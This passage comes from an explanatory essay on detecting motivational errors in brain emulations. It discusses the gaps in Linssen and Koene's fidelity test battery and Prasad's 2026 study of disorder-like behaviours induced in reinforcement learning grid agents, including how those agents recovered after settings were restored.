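Errors shared by many emulations may be easier to detect, because they may affect those emulations alike. Suppose a company used the same wrong receptor constant for 100 people and tested each person once before the scan and once after. The noise in the average difference would be a tenth as large as for one person, so the company could detect a common shift of about 0.18 standard deviations. This would work only if the error pushed most people in the same direction, which it might not, since the same change in dopamine can help one person and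 harm another.

### Whether existing test batteries cover motivation

Linssen and Koene define an emulation's fidelity as how closely its characteristics match the original person's across a battery of standard tests. An emulation of someone with dyslexia should therefore also have dyslexia. By the same reasoning, an emulation of an apathetic person should be apathetic.

The examples include tests of memory, language, movement, attention and social understanding, but none of how a person responds to effort, delay or risk, or of how much rewards matter to them. The nearest is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people work out a sorting rule from feedback and adjust when it changes. It could reveal some faults in learning, but it does not measure how much the person cares about being right. The Tower of London puzzle measures how well someone can plan, but not model-based weight, which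 is how much they rely on planning when nobody has asked them to.

An apathetic emulation might do well on the whole battery, because an examiner would tell it what to do and when to start. The games described earlier, which involve effort, waiting and gambling, would reveal some of the problems the battery misses, but someone would also need to observe what the emulation did when left alone.

Linssen and Koene consider even a comprehensive battery of tests necessary but not sufficient. They also warn that uploading itself could change a person's needs, desires and goals, because the person would no longer have their biological body. If an emulated cook lost interest in food, the cause might be a fault in the emulated dopamine system or an ordinary reaction to no longer needing to eat. They suggest giving the first tests immediately after the upload, before such reactions have much time to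 develop.

Early testing would miss errors that build up through learning, though it is still sensible. An emulation with a faulty learning rate could have exactly the right preferences on the first day and still gradually give up its choir. An engineer would have to test the emulation's learning rates directly, or test its preferences again months later, when it would be harder to tell a fault from a normal change of mind.

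### Disorder-like behaviour in artificial agents

Researchers can deliberately introduce an error into an artificial agent and follow its effects, an experiment that would be unethical in people. Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, did this with programs that learn by trial and error to reach a goal on a grid. Changing one setting at a time produced behaviour resembling seven disorders. The table shows five of them, and its last column gives the results when the most severely affected agents continued training with the setting back to normal.

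| Disorder | Setting changed | Behaviour measured | Normal agents | Strongest setting | After restoring the setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | A cost for moving forward | Share of actions that moved forward | 81% | 0% | 20% |
| Anxiety | A penalty for having a threat in view | Choice of a larger reward near lava | 73% | 0% | 20% |
| Addiction | A repeatable bonus on one square | Time spent on that square | 0% | 76% | 0% |
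| Compulsive checking | A shrinking bonus for returning to a checkpoint | Rate of checking | 0% | 29% | 0% |
| Mania | A penalty for having no threat in view | Deaths in lava | 0% | 70% | 0% |

The recovery results are the most relevant to emulation. The addicted, checking and manic agents returned to normal, but most of the anxious ones did not. There were only five anxious runs, and the reported average and margin of error are consistent with one run recovering completely and the other four not at all. The agents that did not recover kept taking the safe route, so they never learned that the penalty had gone. After Prasad temporarily penalised the safe route, the agents chose the larger reward 93 per cent of the time in tests without that penalty. As with apathy, correcting an emulation's settings might not be enough to repair it.

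Manic agents often died in lava, but not if Prasad also lowered their discount factor, γ, which made them more impatient. Reaching the lava took several steps, and the impatient agents did not make the effort. An engineer who found only the impatience and corrected it would make the agent much more likely to die in lava.

The experiment also shows how a test can miss an error. In a three-dimensional version of the task, the anxiety setting had no visible effect because even the normal agents always avoided the threat, so anxiety could not increase avoidance.

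It is much less clear what such a map shows about brains. None of the settings represents a neuromodulator, and all but the discount factor change the rewards. An agent that loses points for each step forward, for example, has good reason to stand still. In effect, Prasad changed what the agents were pursuing, whereas an error in emulating dopamine might leave a person's goals the same but change how they pursue them.

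Prasad also adjusted some settings until they produced the intended behaviour. Prasad first tried to model compulsive checking by penalising uncertainty, but this made the agents check less. The study can therefore show that a setting is enough to produce a behaviour in these agents, but not that the same behaviour in people has the same cause. Prasad calls the results computational analogies and has not compared them with data from people or animals. They may be most useful for suggesting experiments, such as controlling dopamine in animals to check whether a learned avoidance outlasts its cause.

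### Errors larger than any seen in patients

The map's main weakness is that it relies on people whose brains work well enough for them to live and take part in studies. Patients usually differ only modestly from other people on these parameters, and the drug studies used doses that were safe for healthy volunteers. An emulation's errors could fall far outside that range. For example, it might lack a type of receptor, or have ten times the normal amount of dopamine in one region.

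A very large error would often be easier to detect, but its effects would be harder to predict. In Prasad's depression experiment, the share of forward moves fell from 81 per cent to 71 per cent as the penalty for moving rose from zero to 0.02. At a penalty of 0.05, the agents stopped moving forward altogether, whereas a straight line through the first two points gives 56 per cent. A map of how small errors change behaviour would not have shown this collapse.

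Such errors could become more common if companies sell cheaper emulations that leave out more biological detail, as Linssen and Koene expect. They warn that these cheaper emulations might make people prone to mental disorders, including some that do not occur in nature. Psychiatrists would have no biological patients with those disorders to compare the emulation with, and a drug that helps people with similar symptoms might act on a part of the brain that the company had left out.
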